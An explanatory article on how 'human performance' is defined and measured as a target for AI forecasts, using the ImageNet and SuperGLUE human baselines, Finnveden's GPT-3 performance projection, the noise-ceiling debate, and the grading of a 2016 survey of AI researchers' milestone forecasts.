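# "Human performance" as a target for AI forecasts: benchmark thresholds and general judgements of parity

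## What a forecast of "human performance" leaves open

Many forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) choose "human performance" as their target, the event or threshold they are predicting. Survey designers ask researchers when machines will match people at some task, forecasting websites take predictions on the date of human-level AI, and companies announce that a system has passed the human score on a test. Somebody has to define human performance before anyone can say whether a system has reached it, and two people who define it differently can date the same milestone years apart.

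A well-known case in image recognition comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, a laboratory at Stanford University ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs from part of the collection into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong. Google's entry, GoogLeNet, won in 2014 with an error rate of 6.7%. To find out how a person would do, Andrej Karpathy, a graduate student in the laboratory, built a web page with the same task and did it himself. He describes this in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) (GoogLeNet is a ConvNet, a type of neural network). The main labeller, called annotator A1 in the full account of the contest by Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more from the test set and got 5.1%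 of them wrong. This rate became the human level on ImageNet, although Karpathy's labelling page presents it as the rate of "our best annotators" after "a lot of training".

A second annotator practised on only 100 images and then got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of those errors happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. Both people labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but five. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore put the error rate of an "optimistic" human, who always gives the better of the two answers, at 2.4%. The paper thus gives three human error rates, and the highest is five times the lowest.

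In 2015 Microsoft announced that its system had "for the first time eclipsed" people at the task, with an error rate of 4.94%. It beat A1 by 0.16 of a percentage point, or two or three photographs in A1's sample. Chance could easily have moved A1's score by half a point either way. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* dates programs' passing the level of a beginner to 2012 and the top of the human range to 2015.

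*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) cast doubt on the later date. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people far more thoroughly, with a 400-page labelling guide, and accepted any label that correctly described something in the picture, since about a fifth of the photographs had more than one correct label. The five scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. All of them beat the performance level of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of them. Because the study changed both the training and the marking, it is unclear how much of the five-year delay comes from each. All five labellers also co-wrote the study, and three of them had seen the test images months before, though the top scorer was one of the two who had not.

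### Writing and resolving a question

A forecasting question is a question about the future with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, a writer submits the question, some background and the criteria, and volunteer moderators review them. Forecasters then enter predictions until a closing date. When the outcome is known, an administrator uses the criteria to resolve the question, and the site scores the forecasters. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* leave the administrator as little discretion as possible. Writers have to define their terms, name a source for the answer, add a fallback in case the source stops publishing, and settle edge cases in advance. The site strongly discourages changes after a question opens, since people have already made predictions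 based on the old wording.

The guidelines also include the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without first asking what the writer meant. "Will AI reach human performance at recognising images by 2015?" fails because a clairvoyant who had read both Russakovsky and Shankar would ask which humans the writer had in mind.

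Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. Recruiting and testing a group of people takes longer than that, so a question about human performance will usually rely on a published human score, and therefore on whatever choices went into measuring it.

### Benchmarks and their human baselines

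Most of those scores come from benchmarks. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) defines a benchmark as a set of data and a metric that together represent a task or ability, and that a research community has adopted to compare methods. A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people obtained on such a test under particular conditions. The paper includes a stated human performance level among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark, because a score of 71% is hard to interpret without one.

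Benchmark developers often don't report how they measured human performance. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a program answers a question about an image. Fifty-two of the reports had no human evaluation. Another 28% gave a human score but not the number of people tested, which leaves at most about a fifth with both. Only one report stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation. The original studies may have been run well, but readers can no longer find out how they were run.

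The missing details can change whether a model counts as matching human performance. Kang and colleagues had 120 people answer questions on 960 images under four conditions, varying whether the image appeared for 80 milliseconds or as long as the person liked, and whether the question came before or after it. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image briefly and then got the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time with the image. On one of the ten benchmarks, accuracy differed by 24 points between conditions. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same items, 13 beat the people in the first of these conditions, but only six beat those in the second.

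For V\*, a test about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. Kang's participants scored 60.6% at best, with only two answers to choose from. Their score comes from a different experiment and is no more correct than the published one, since they probably could not make out the details on a fixed-size screen with no zoom.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, covers much of what is missing here. It requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the test conditions and the resources they could use. Developers must also justify the summary statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. Full reporting lets a forecaster see which choices went into a baseline, but it doesn't determine what those choices should be.

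### The free parameters

The largest choice is which people to compare the AI system with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks as the AI system under the same conditions. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Others would set norms by the population of the whole world. The baseline in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, comes from a much narrower group: biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of programming in Python. Even after the sample is chosen, the required score remains open. Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that scores above the median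 person in all ten of their categories of mental ability from one at the 99th percentile in all ten, and either could be called human-level.

A forecast of "human performance" can also leave open whether "human" means one person or several. ARC-AGI is a series of tests that began with coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the hidden tasks of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every task. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team tested 407 members of the public for the second version and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. "Humans can solve 100% of the tasks" is therefore true of the group, partly because of how the team picked the tasks, but it doesn't indicate what one person would score.

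The human level in the same data also depends on the statistic used. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by task, and in 66% of their attempts at single test grids. An AI system that scored 70% would be below the human level by the first measure and above it by the second. Tests also differ in whether they compare AI systems with typical or best human performance. The human level in *ABC-Bench* is the mean expert score. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, at least two experts attempt each task and the baseline is the best attempt, so it's possible that no single expert reached it across the whole test. A test may also measure something other than accuracy. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines beating the third ARC test as solving unfamiliar games in as few moves as people need, so a program that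 wins every game by trial and error can still fall short.

Whether a network matches people on ImageNet depends on which categories are counted. Of the 1,000 categories, 590 are inanimate objects and 118 are breeds of dog, which people are poor at identifying. In tests by Shankar and colleagues, the best labeller and the best network were about level over the full set, but on the objects alone the labeller scored above 99% and the network 95%. On a second set of photographs, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier collected by nearly the same procedure, the best network scored only 89% on objects, while the best labeller stayed above 99%. A forecast of parity "on ImageNet" for 2020 would have been right for the benchmark as a whole, even though the best labeller still did better on objects, which make up most of the categories.

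The time and tools allowed vary just as widely. The biologists in *ABC-Bench* had up to five hours a task, for $200 each, and could not use AI; the organisers checked screenshots to make sure. The experts in *TasteVal* could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they worked with the same AI coding model, Opus 4.8, as the systems under test. *TasteVal*'s expert level is therefore that of an expert with an AI assistant.

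People rarely consider cost until a particular case makes it matter. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the first ARC test at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the first time a system passed the "nominal human baseline", presumably calling it nominal because two people had scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, puts the human cost at $0.30 to $0.60 a task, assuming a minute or two of work at median wages. A forecasting question that capped cost anywhere near that figure would have stayed open in 2024, while one without a cap might have resolved. The human figure is uncertain, since Chollet's participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each task they got right. By early 2026 a Google model listed in the survey had scored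 84.7% at $0.17 a task, so a cost cap would have changed the resolution date on this test by a year or so.

Human performance depends on the year in which it is measured, because people's training and tools change. This is easy to forget, since people themselves stay roughly the same. The human in the 2014 ImageNet comparison had 13 example pictures per category to go by, while the best human in the 2020 comparison had months of organised training. An expert who codes with Opus 4.8 can presumably run more experiments in a day than the same expert could a few years earlier. A question about when AI will match "experts" in 2035 could mean the experts of today or those of 2035, equipped with everything AI has given them by then. The second target is harder to reach and might rise as AI systems improve.

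### When a target is worth forecasting

A writer could fix every one of these parameters and still have a target that tells nobody much. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, in a research agenda on AI governance for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out what a good forecasting target needs. One of the requirements is accuracy. Let E be the occurrence, or near occurrence, of some important event, and let Y mean that the target has been reached. Dafoe wants

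P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1.

The two conditions are that the target has almost certainly been met if the important event has happened or is close, and has almost certainly not been met if the event is not close. For example, E could be "programs recognise what is in photographs as well as trained people do" and Y could be "a program's error on the ImageNet contest falls below 5.1%". On Shankar and colleagues' evidence, Y happened in 2015 without E, so the target failed the second condition.

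How close to 1 is close enough depends on how likely E was to begin with. A reader who learns that a target has been met wants to know the probability of E given Y, which by Bayes' rule is

P(E | Y) = P(Y | E) P(E) / [P(Y | E) P(E) + P(Y | not E) P(not E)].

Suppose E has a 5% chance of being near, and both of Dafoe's probabilities are 0.95. Then P(E | Y), the probability that E is near given that the target has been met, is only 50%. If both probabilities are 0.99, it rises to about 84%. People usually think dramatic milestones are unlikely in the near term, so these milestones need the most accurate indicators.

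Dafoe gives two reasons why an indicator can fail. People may find a way to game it and reach Y while E is still far off. Or the indicator may depend on something irrelevant, such as whether researchers have made the target a symbol and put a lot of effort into reaching it.

These problems take several forms. The simplest is ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning. Metaculus gives the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which nobody could resolve without first deciding what counts as a goal. A question can also be underspecified, meaning that its criteria don't cover an outcome that then occurs, even though each word may be clear. Suppose a question resolves "yes" when a study finds that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than human transcribers, and the study finds fewer errors in business meetings and more everywhere else. The administrator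 could not resolve the question from the criteria alone.

A spurious resolution meets the wording of a question's criteria in a way the question's writer did not intend. ImageNet's five-guess rule can produce one. Shankar and colleagues point out that the contest has five categories of turtle, so a program that cannot tell a mud turtle from a terrapin can name all five and score full marks on turtles. A question that used this rule to test whether AI can identify turtles would resolve "yes" without showing that it can.

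Trivial pathways are harder to spot in advance, because the criteria work as intended but the answer depends on something uninteresting. If a question asks when a program will beat the best people at a video game that only a few hobbyists work on, the date depends mostly on whether a well-funded laboratory takes an interest, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty. The last common failure is a badly set parameter, a number in the question that removes the uncertainty worth asking about. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of ImageNet's own labels were wrong. The answer to a question about when a program would reach zero errors would have depended on those labels, regardless of progress in computer vision. Dafoe makes the related point that if every target has less than a 1% chance of coming true soon, forecasters learn little when they all fail.

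### Two kinds of target

Tighter rules remove ambiguity but can make other problems worse. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which may be clearly worded but miss what the asker cares about. Gil's example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the market resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it. A trusted arbiter with some discretion could have followed the question's intent. But when an arbiter has discretion, forecasters have to predict the arbiter's judgement as well as the event, and some will not bother.

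Forecasts of human performance fall on either side of this trade-off. A system meets a benchmark-specific target by reaching a stated score, often a human baseline, on a named test. One example is "error below 5.1% on the ImageNet contest". Anyone can check such a target in minutes, but it depends on every choice that went into the baseline. General subjective parity means that human evaluators broadly agree that an AI system is as good as people, either at some task or in general. Evaluators here are people who judge the system's output or ability, not the people whose own performance sets a baseline. Some question writers have used this kind of target by letting a council of experts decide, as one group did in 2019.

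Dafoe's agenda allows both benchmark thresholds and general judgements of parity. Dafoe asks for "well specified" targets, which can be either a commonly agreed objective metric or a subjective target on which judges are likely to agree. The second option depends on how likely the judges are to agree. Judges can weigh things that no test includes and notice when a system has learned the test and little else, but they also have to be chosen, and the criteria must state what they look at and how many of them have to agree.

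## The SuperGLUE baseline and the 2020 projection from GPT-3

SuperGLUE is a set of eight tests of English reading and reasoning. Each AI system's score is its average over the eight tests, and the human score is 89.8. "A score above 89.8 on SuperGLUE" is about as simple as a benchmark-specific target can be. In late 2020, when the best systems scored almost as high as people, Lukas Finnveden used SuperGLUE and many other benchmarks to estimate how far language models were from near-perfect scores. Someone who was apparently one of SuperGLUE's creators objected to the estimate at length, and the objection applies to many human baselines.

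### How SuperGLUE got its human score

Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, after about a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, put the human score at 87.1, using non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best model scored 83.9 in late May 2019 and 88.4 by early July. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder set of tasks in *SuperGLUE*.

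The SuperGLUE team chose the eight tasks from about 30 proposals. For each candidate that met their other requirements, they tested people and BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and dropped the task if untrained people did badly or BERT did well. On one rejected task, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%. People led the best baseline model by nearly 20 points when SuperGLUE came out, and some of that lead comes from how the team picked the tasks.

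Wang and colleagues used previously published human scores for four of the tasks. For the other four, they hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples and could check their answers, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. Five workers then answered each of 100 questions (146 for the pronoun task), and the majority answer counted. The human baseline on most of SuperGLUE therefore reflects the combined judgement of five screened amateurs. On one task, WiC, it reflects the average individual, because the researchers who measured it averaged their annotators' scores.

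According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Microsoft's DeBERTa model led the SuperGLUE rankings by March 2021 with a score of 90.3. That was half a point above the human average, a gap about as large as the likely sampling error in that average. On the yes/no task alone, the human score of 89 right answers out of 100 has a standard error of about three points.

The lead is also in the average score, and results differ a lot between tasks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), compared the human scores with those of the five leading systems. The table gives the best score among the five systems on each task, using the first metric where a task has two.

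| Task | What the solver decides | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Whether a speaker believes a statement | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question are true | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a sentence about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 |
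| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 98.6 |

The systems scored higher than humans on five of the eight tasks. On COPA and WSC, no system can beat the human score of 100, which is the maximum, so a forecasting question on whether AI would beat people at every SuperGLUE task could never have resolved "yes".

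### Finnveden's projection

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) started from the results OpenAI published with its language model GPT-3. OpenAI had tested eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3 itself, on the same benchmarks. The projection used their few-shot results, for which OpenAI put a few solved examples in the prompt and did not retrain the model for the task. The developers of the top-ranked SuperGLUE systems had instead fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of each task.

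To compare benchmarks with different scales, Finnveden converted each score into a fraction of the distance between chance and the maximum:

s = (a − r) / (m − r)

Here a is the model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing at random or always giving the most common answer, and m is the maximum score. Finnveden guessed m, setting it about 5% above the human score where a benchmark had one, and called the whole procedure "quite rough". The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, which counted equally in the overall average. Otherwise arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks and improved suddenly at a late stage, would have pulled the average up.

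Finnveden then plotted these scores against each model's language-modelling loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Plotting against model size would have been simpler, but it would have understated what scaling up achieves. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, so the small models were unusually good for their size. Using the loss assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the benchmarks, whatever their size and training.

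The last step turned loss into computing power. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. With the constants that Finnveden used, reaching a loss of L takes roughly

N ≈ 1.35 × 10^14 / L^13.2 parameters and D ≈ 4.24 × 10^13 / L^9.71 tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Multiplying the two expressions makes compute proportional to 1 / L^22.9, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth.

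Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters and ANLI, a test whose question writers tried to fool earlier models. The smaller models made almost no progress on these, and only the largest began to improve. Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves to the results, expecting the lines to be too optimistic above 90% of the maximum and the S-curves to be, if anything, too pessimistic.

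On these fits, near-maximum scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that five or six orders would be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might cut that cost tenfold, even allowing for a shortage of training text, and five to ten years of cheaper hardware would bring it down further, to perhaps $1–10 billion. To estimate the crossing date, when the projected score reaches the threshold, a forecaster would also have to predict how fast training budgets grow.

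Finnveden wanted to use the estimate as evidence about when AI would transform society. Finnveden argued that a model with near-maximum scores would be more than capable of automating a lot of routine customer service and assistant work, but probably not most of the economy. The curves levelled off at a model size close to Ajeya Cotra's median estimate, in a draft report, of how large a transformative model would have to be. Finnveden took this as some support for Cotra's estimate.

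### Human baseline or maximum score

The human baseline and the maximum are only a few points apart, so it may seem unimportant which one a forecaster projects to. On a straight line it is. On an S-curve the choice can change the answer by a factor of a hundred. The S-curve here has the form

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where x counts tenfold increases in compute, x₀ is the point at which the score is halfway to the maximum, and k is the steepness. Solving for x gives

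x − x₀ = (1/k) ln(s / (1 − s)).

The right-hand side grows without limit as s approaches 1. Near the top of the scale, each halving of the remaining gap requires about the same multiple of compute, however few points are left.

If chance on a multiple-choice test is 25%, people score 90% and the maximum is 95%, the human baseline is (90 − 25) / (95 − 25), or about 93% of the way from chance to the maximum. If k is 1, the curve reaches that baseline 2.6 tenfold increases in compute after its halfway point. It reaches 99% of the way, a raw score of 94.3%, after 4.6 such increases. Those last four points or so require about a hundred times more compute. A straight line with the S-curve's midpoint slope would cover them with less than a doubling.

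Finnveden's guess for the maximum, the human score plus 5%, also affects the forecast for reaching the human score itself. If the true maximum is 100% and the curve has the same midpoint and steepness, the human baseline is only 87% of the way up, and a model reaches it with about a fifth of the compute that it would need under Finnveden's guess.

### The noise ceiling

The most detailed criticism came in the comments on Finnveden's post, from a natural language processing researcher who referred to GLUE's creators as "we". The commenter appears to be Julian Michael, a co-author of SuperGLUE.

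Michael's main point was that "human-level performance" on a test like SuperGLUE is much weaker than "human equivalence". Annotators read a short text with no context and no stake in the result, and they disagree about how to interpret unclear cases. A human score of 90% may therefore reflect ambiguity in a tenth or more of the questions, and be a poor measure of how hard the task is. An AI system can match that score by giving any plausible answer to the unclear questions. To be equivalent to a person, it would have to be sensitive to whatever makes a person settle on one reading, which the test cannot detect. Michael called the top of such a scale a noise ceiling, the score above which a test can no longer distinguish between systems because its labels are ambiguous or wrong.

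Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, of which 80 are clear. Careful readers split evenly on the other 20, and the official label is whatever one annotator happened to choose. Model A understands every text as well as a careful person does. Model B misreads some of the clear questions, but it has learned from the training examples to copy the annotators' habits, such as answering "no" whenever a text contains a negation.

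| | Clear questions right (of 80) | Ambiguous questions right (of 20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Model B | 76 | 16 | 92 |

Model B scores above the noise ceiling of 90 and so counts as beating humans, even though it gets four questions wrong that any attentive person would get right. Using a committee of five people would not raise the human score here, because a majority vote removes careless mistakes but doesn't help on questions where people are evenly divided.

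Michael concluded that, with a ceiling so low, a human-level score doesn't show that a model is reliable, because nobody would rely on the humans either if the result mattered. An older example he gave is the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammatical structure marked. Programs now have a lower error rate on it than the estimated error rate of its labels, yet researchers have not solved grammar in any useful sense. Michael thought it would be better to test models by making small changes to a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should, or by finding questions on which people agree and the model is wrong. Models did much worse on tests like these.

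Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but didn't think it was the right target. People and AI systems work so differently that each will be better at some things, more or less at random. By the time AI is better at everything, it will already be vastly better at most things, and Finnveden thought the moment that matters for society is probably when it first overtakes people at most things. Finnveden gave the example of chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a long time afterwards. Waiting until computers were better in every situation would have dated the milestone at least 20 years too late.

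Finnveden cared about breadth because a model fine-tuned on one benchmark might reach the human score by learning that dataset's quirks, which would not be very impressive. A single model that reached the human score on almost all the benchmarks, with at most 100 examples of each, would have much less opportunity to learn such quirks.

Using many benchmarks helps with quirks of individual datasets, but it helps less with flaws that many datasets share, and plenty of language benchmarks got their labels in the same way, from people judging short texts out of context. Finnveden and Michael also disagreed about how hard the questions were. Finnveden guessed that 90% on most of these benchmarks would mean at least 99% in ordinary use, because the benchmark makers had selected difficult and ambiguous questions. Michael replied that makers mostly select for convenience, and that many models with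 high scores failed within five minutes of casual testing.

### Later checks on the labels

Declerck and colleagues went through SuperGLUE's questions by hand and found the kind of labels that Michael had described. In a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labelled true and "The object's mass" false. According to a BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "yes". Such labels may partly explain why people scored lowest on MultiRC and WiC. However, the examples come from tasks where the human score already looked suspiciously low, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

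In a small experiment on WiC, 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen judged whether a word had the same sense in both sentences of six pairs from the test. For "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", 14 said the senses differed and 11 said they matched; the official label is a match. Two other pairs split 16 to 9. Six pairs are too few to estimate the ceiling, but these splits are close to the even division in the example above.

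The best evidence comes from GLUE. As Declerck and colleagues recount, Nangia and Bowman also compared people with AI systems on only the questions where all five annotators agreed. If ambiguity had been lowering people's scores, their advantage should grow on these questions, and it did, by more than three points on average. In the example above, the careful person is two points behind Model B on the full test but five points ahead on the clear questions (100% against 95%). On some tasks the AI systems scored lower on the unanimous questions than on the full test. Model B's score does not drop in this way, but the score of a model that read less well and had learned the annotators' habits better could. Other researchers had found that models could do surprisingly well on several tests of whether one text implies another without seeing the first text.

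Poor conditions for the human participants could also explain part of the gap. On BoolQ, people answered only 3% of the questions that the systems answered. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence that the models of the time had superhuman language understanding, and that nobody had run the comparison well enough to show that people were still better.

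In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger check on different tests. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and had 117 people answer them on sliders from 0 to 100. On average, the participants' answers agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so a model that answered exactly as the participants did would fail that test.

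Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because their subjects are open to interpretation, so the figure shouldn't carry over to tests with more definite answers. Some of the disagreement may also come from the sliders, since many people gave intermediate ratings that a yes/no label cannot express. But participants were often confident in those ratings, which suggests they were not simply unsure.

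The study also distinguishes human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like systems, which also share people's uncertainty, spread of opinions and typical mistakes. Michael's "human equivalence" partly conflates the two. A program can prove theorems at a human level using methods completely unlike people's, and that would be enough for most forecasts about the effects of AI. On questions of tact or humour, where the only standard is what people think, it is hard to say what a human-level score would mean unless the answers are also human-like.

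### What later models did

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden 2023), which collects the posts, describes these additions as a check on the projection's accuracy. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, about 60 times as many as GPT-3, and its average on the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison was right on the trend. It did better than expected on grade-school science questions and worse than expected on pronouns and on reading that involves arithmetic.

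That result supports the method, though not quite the original numbers. By 2023 Finnveden had refitted the curves to include PaLM and had switched to the newer Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to reach a given loss with less compute. The switch alone brought the forecast improvement forward, even without data from new models. The 2020 version was about right on the general course of improvement but probably overestimated the compute it would take.

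The top of the curve remained uncertain. In 2023 Finnveden estimated from the updated graph that reaching 90% of the maximum would take about one more order of magnitude of compute, and reaching 95% about three. Raising the threshold by five points therefore multiplied the compute needed by about 100, as in the worked example. A reader objected that S-curves extrapolate this kind of progress badly, and Finnveden accepted that how quickly models improve on chance may be a poor guide to how quickly they approach the maximum.

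The date when models reached the human score also depended heavily on whether they were fine-tuned. Fine-tuned systems passed SuperGLUE's human baseline of 89.8 within months of the original post. But in early 2023 ChatGPT, with no fine-tuning for the tasks and no examples in the prompt, was still well below human performance. It scored 85.2 on RTE, compared with 93.6 for people, and 64.6 on WiC, compared with 80.0, according to results cited by Declerck and colleagues. A forecaster who had general-purpose models in mind but wrote only "AI passes the human baseline on SuperGLUE" would have seen the question resolve at least two years too early.

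OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks that Finnveden had been tracking, so the comparison with GPT-4 was limited to those four. By 2026 researchers were testing leading systems on newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal. Someone may have to go back and run an older benchmark to check a long-range forecast tied to it.

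## The "as well as a human" milestones in surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers describe the human standard in words instead of relying on one test. They ask when a machine will do a task as well as a particular kind of person. These targets avoid the quirks of a single dataset, but somebody has to decide later whether a system has met them. People who graded the first of these surveys disagreed about several of its targets.

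### The 32 milestones of 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people and 352 replied. They asked about 32 milestones and put each one to a random group of 24 to 52 respondents. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

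The human standard differs between milestones. Each forecast in this table is the number of years after 2016 at which the respondents' combined probability reached 50%.

| Task | Human standard | Forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | The median clothing store employee | 5.6 |
| Playing StarCraft II, a strategy game | The best players | 6.0 |
| Answering simple factual questions using the internet | An expert on the topic, also with internet access | 7.2 |
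| Transcribing speech | A typical person | 7.8 |
| Translating text | A fluent speaker with no skill at translation | 8.0 |
| Playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes' practice | A novice | 12.4 |
| Translating a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | A team of experts | 16.6 |

Some milestones define the human standard precisely. A laundry robot has to work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and a StarCraft program has to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time". For translation, the standard is "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". Other milestones depend on an evaluator. A computer reading aloud has to produce a recording that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener", and a history essay has to be good enough to earn high grades at school.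 For a bestselling novel or a Top 40 song, the evaluators are in effect the buyers.

These distinctions are easily lost in summaries. The milestones charted in Grace's own paper all require "human expert/professional performance", according to the caption, but they include transcription at the level of a typical person and translation at the level of an unskilled one.

### How two graders scored the forecasts

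In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander counted 11 of the 32 milestones as met. Another grader had counted 10 a few months earlier, in February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The two lists differ only on the history essay. The earlier grader could not find a school essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks, and knew of a teacher who had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. Alexander counted the milestone as met in 2023, which was the experts' median forecast.

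That near-agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders had compared notes and the earlier grader had changed two verdicts after discussion. The first was on StarCraft, where DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best. The grader eventually decided that this fell short of the milestone's wording, "the best human players". The second was on explaining a program's moves in terms a layman could follow, for any computer game that machines play well. The grader switched this to "met" partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well when the grader played Scrabble with it, but that is weak evidence for a claim about all such games.

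The grader also had to interpret a milestone on writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort. Under the criteria, the system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's Codex could write the code, but its training data included many quicksort programs. The grader passed Codex by taking "given" to mean what the user supplies with the request. Codex would fail if "given" also covered training data. This is another underspecified question, because the survey doesn't settle which reading is correct.

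The earlier grader measured the experts' accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to milestone i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19 on the original verdicts and 0.21 on the revised ones.

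All of that change came from the milestone on explaining moves. The grader had rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. A milestone with a 10% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if it is not met and 0.81 if it is, so changing the verdict moves the average over 32 milestones by 0.025. StarCraft had a forecast of 50%, which adds 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. The verdicts on the essay and translation were debatable. Accepting the essay would have raised the score to 0.24. Accepting translation too, which at least one reader of the grading had planned to do, would have raised it to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The rounding exaggerates these changes, since many of the experts' real probabilities for early 2023 were probably somewhat above 10%.

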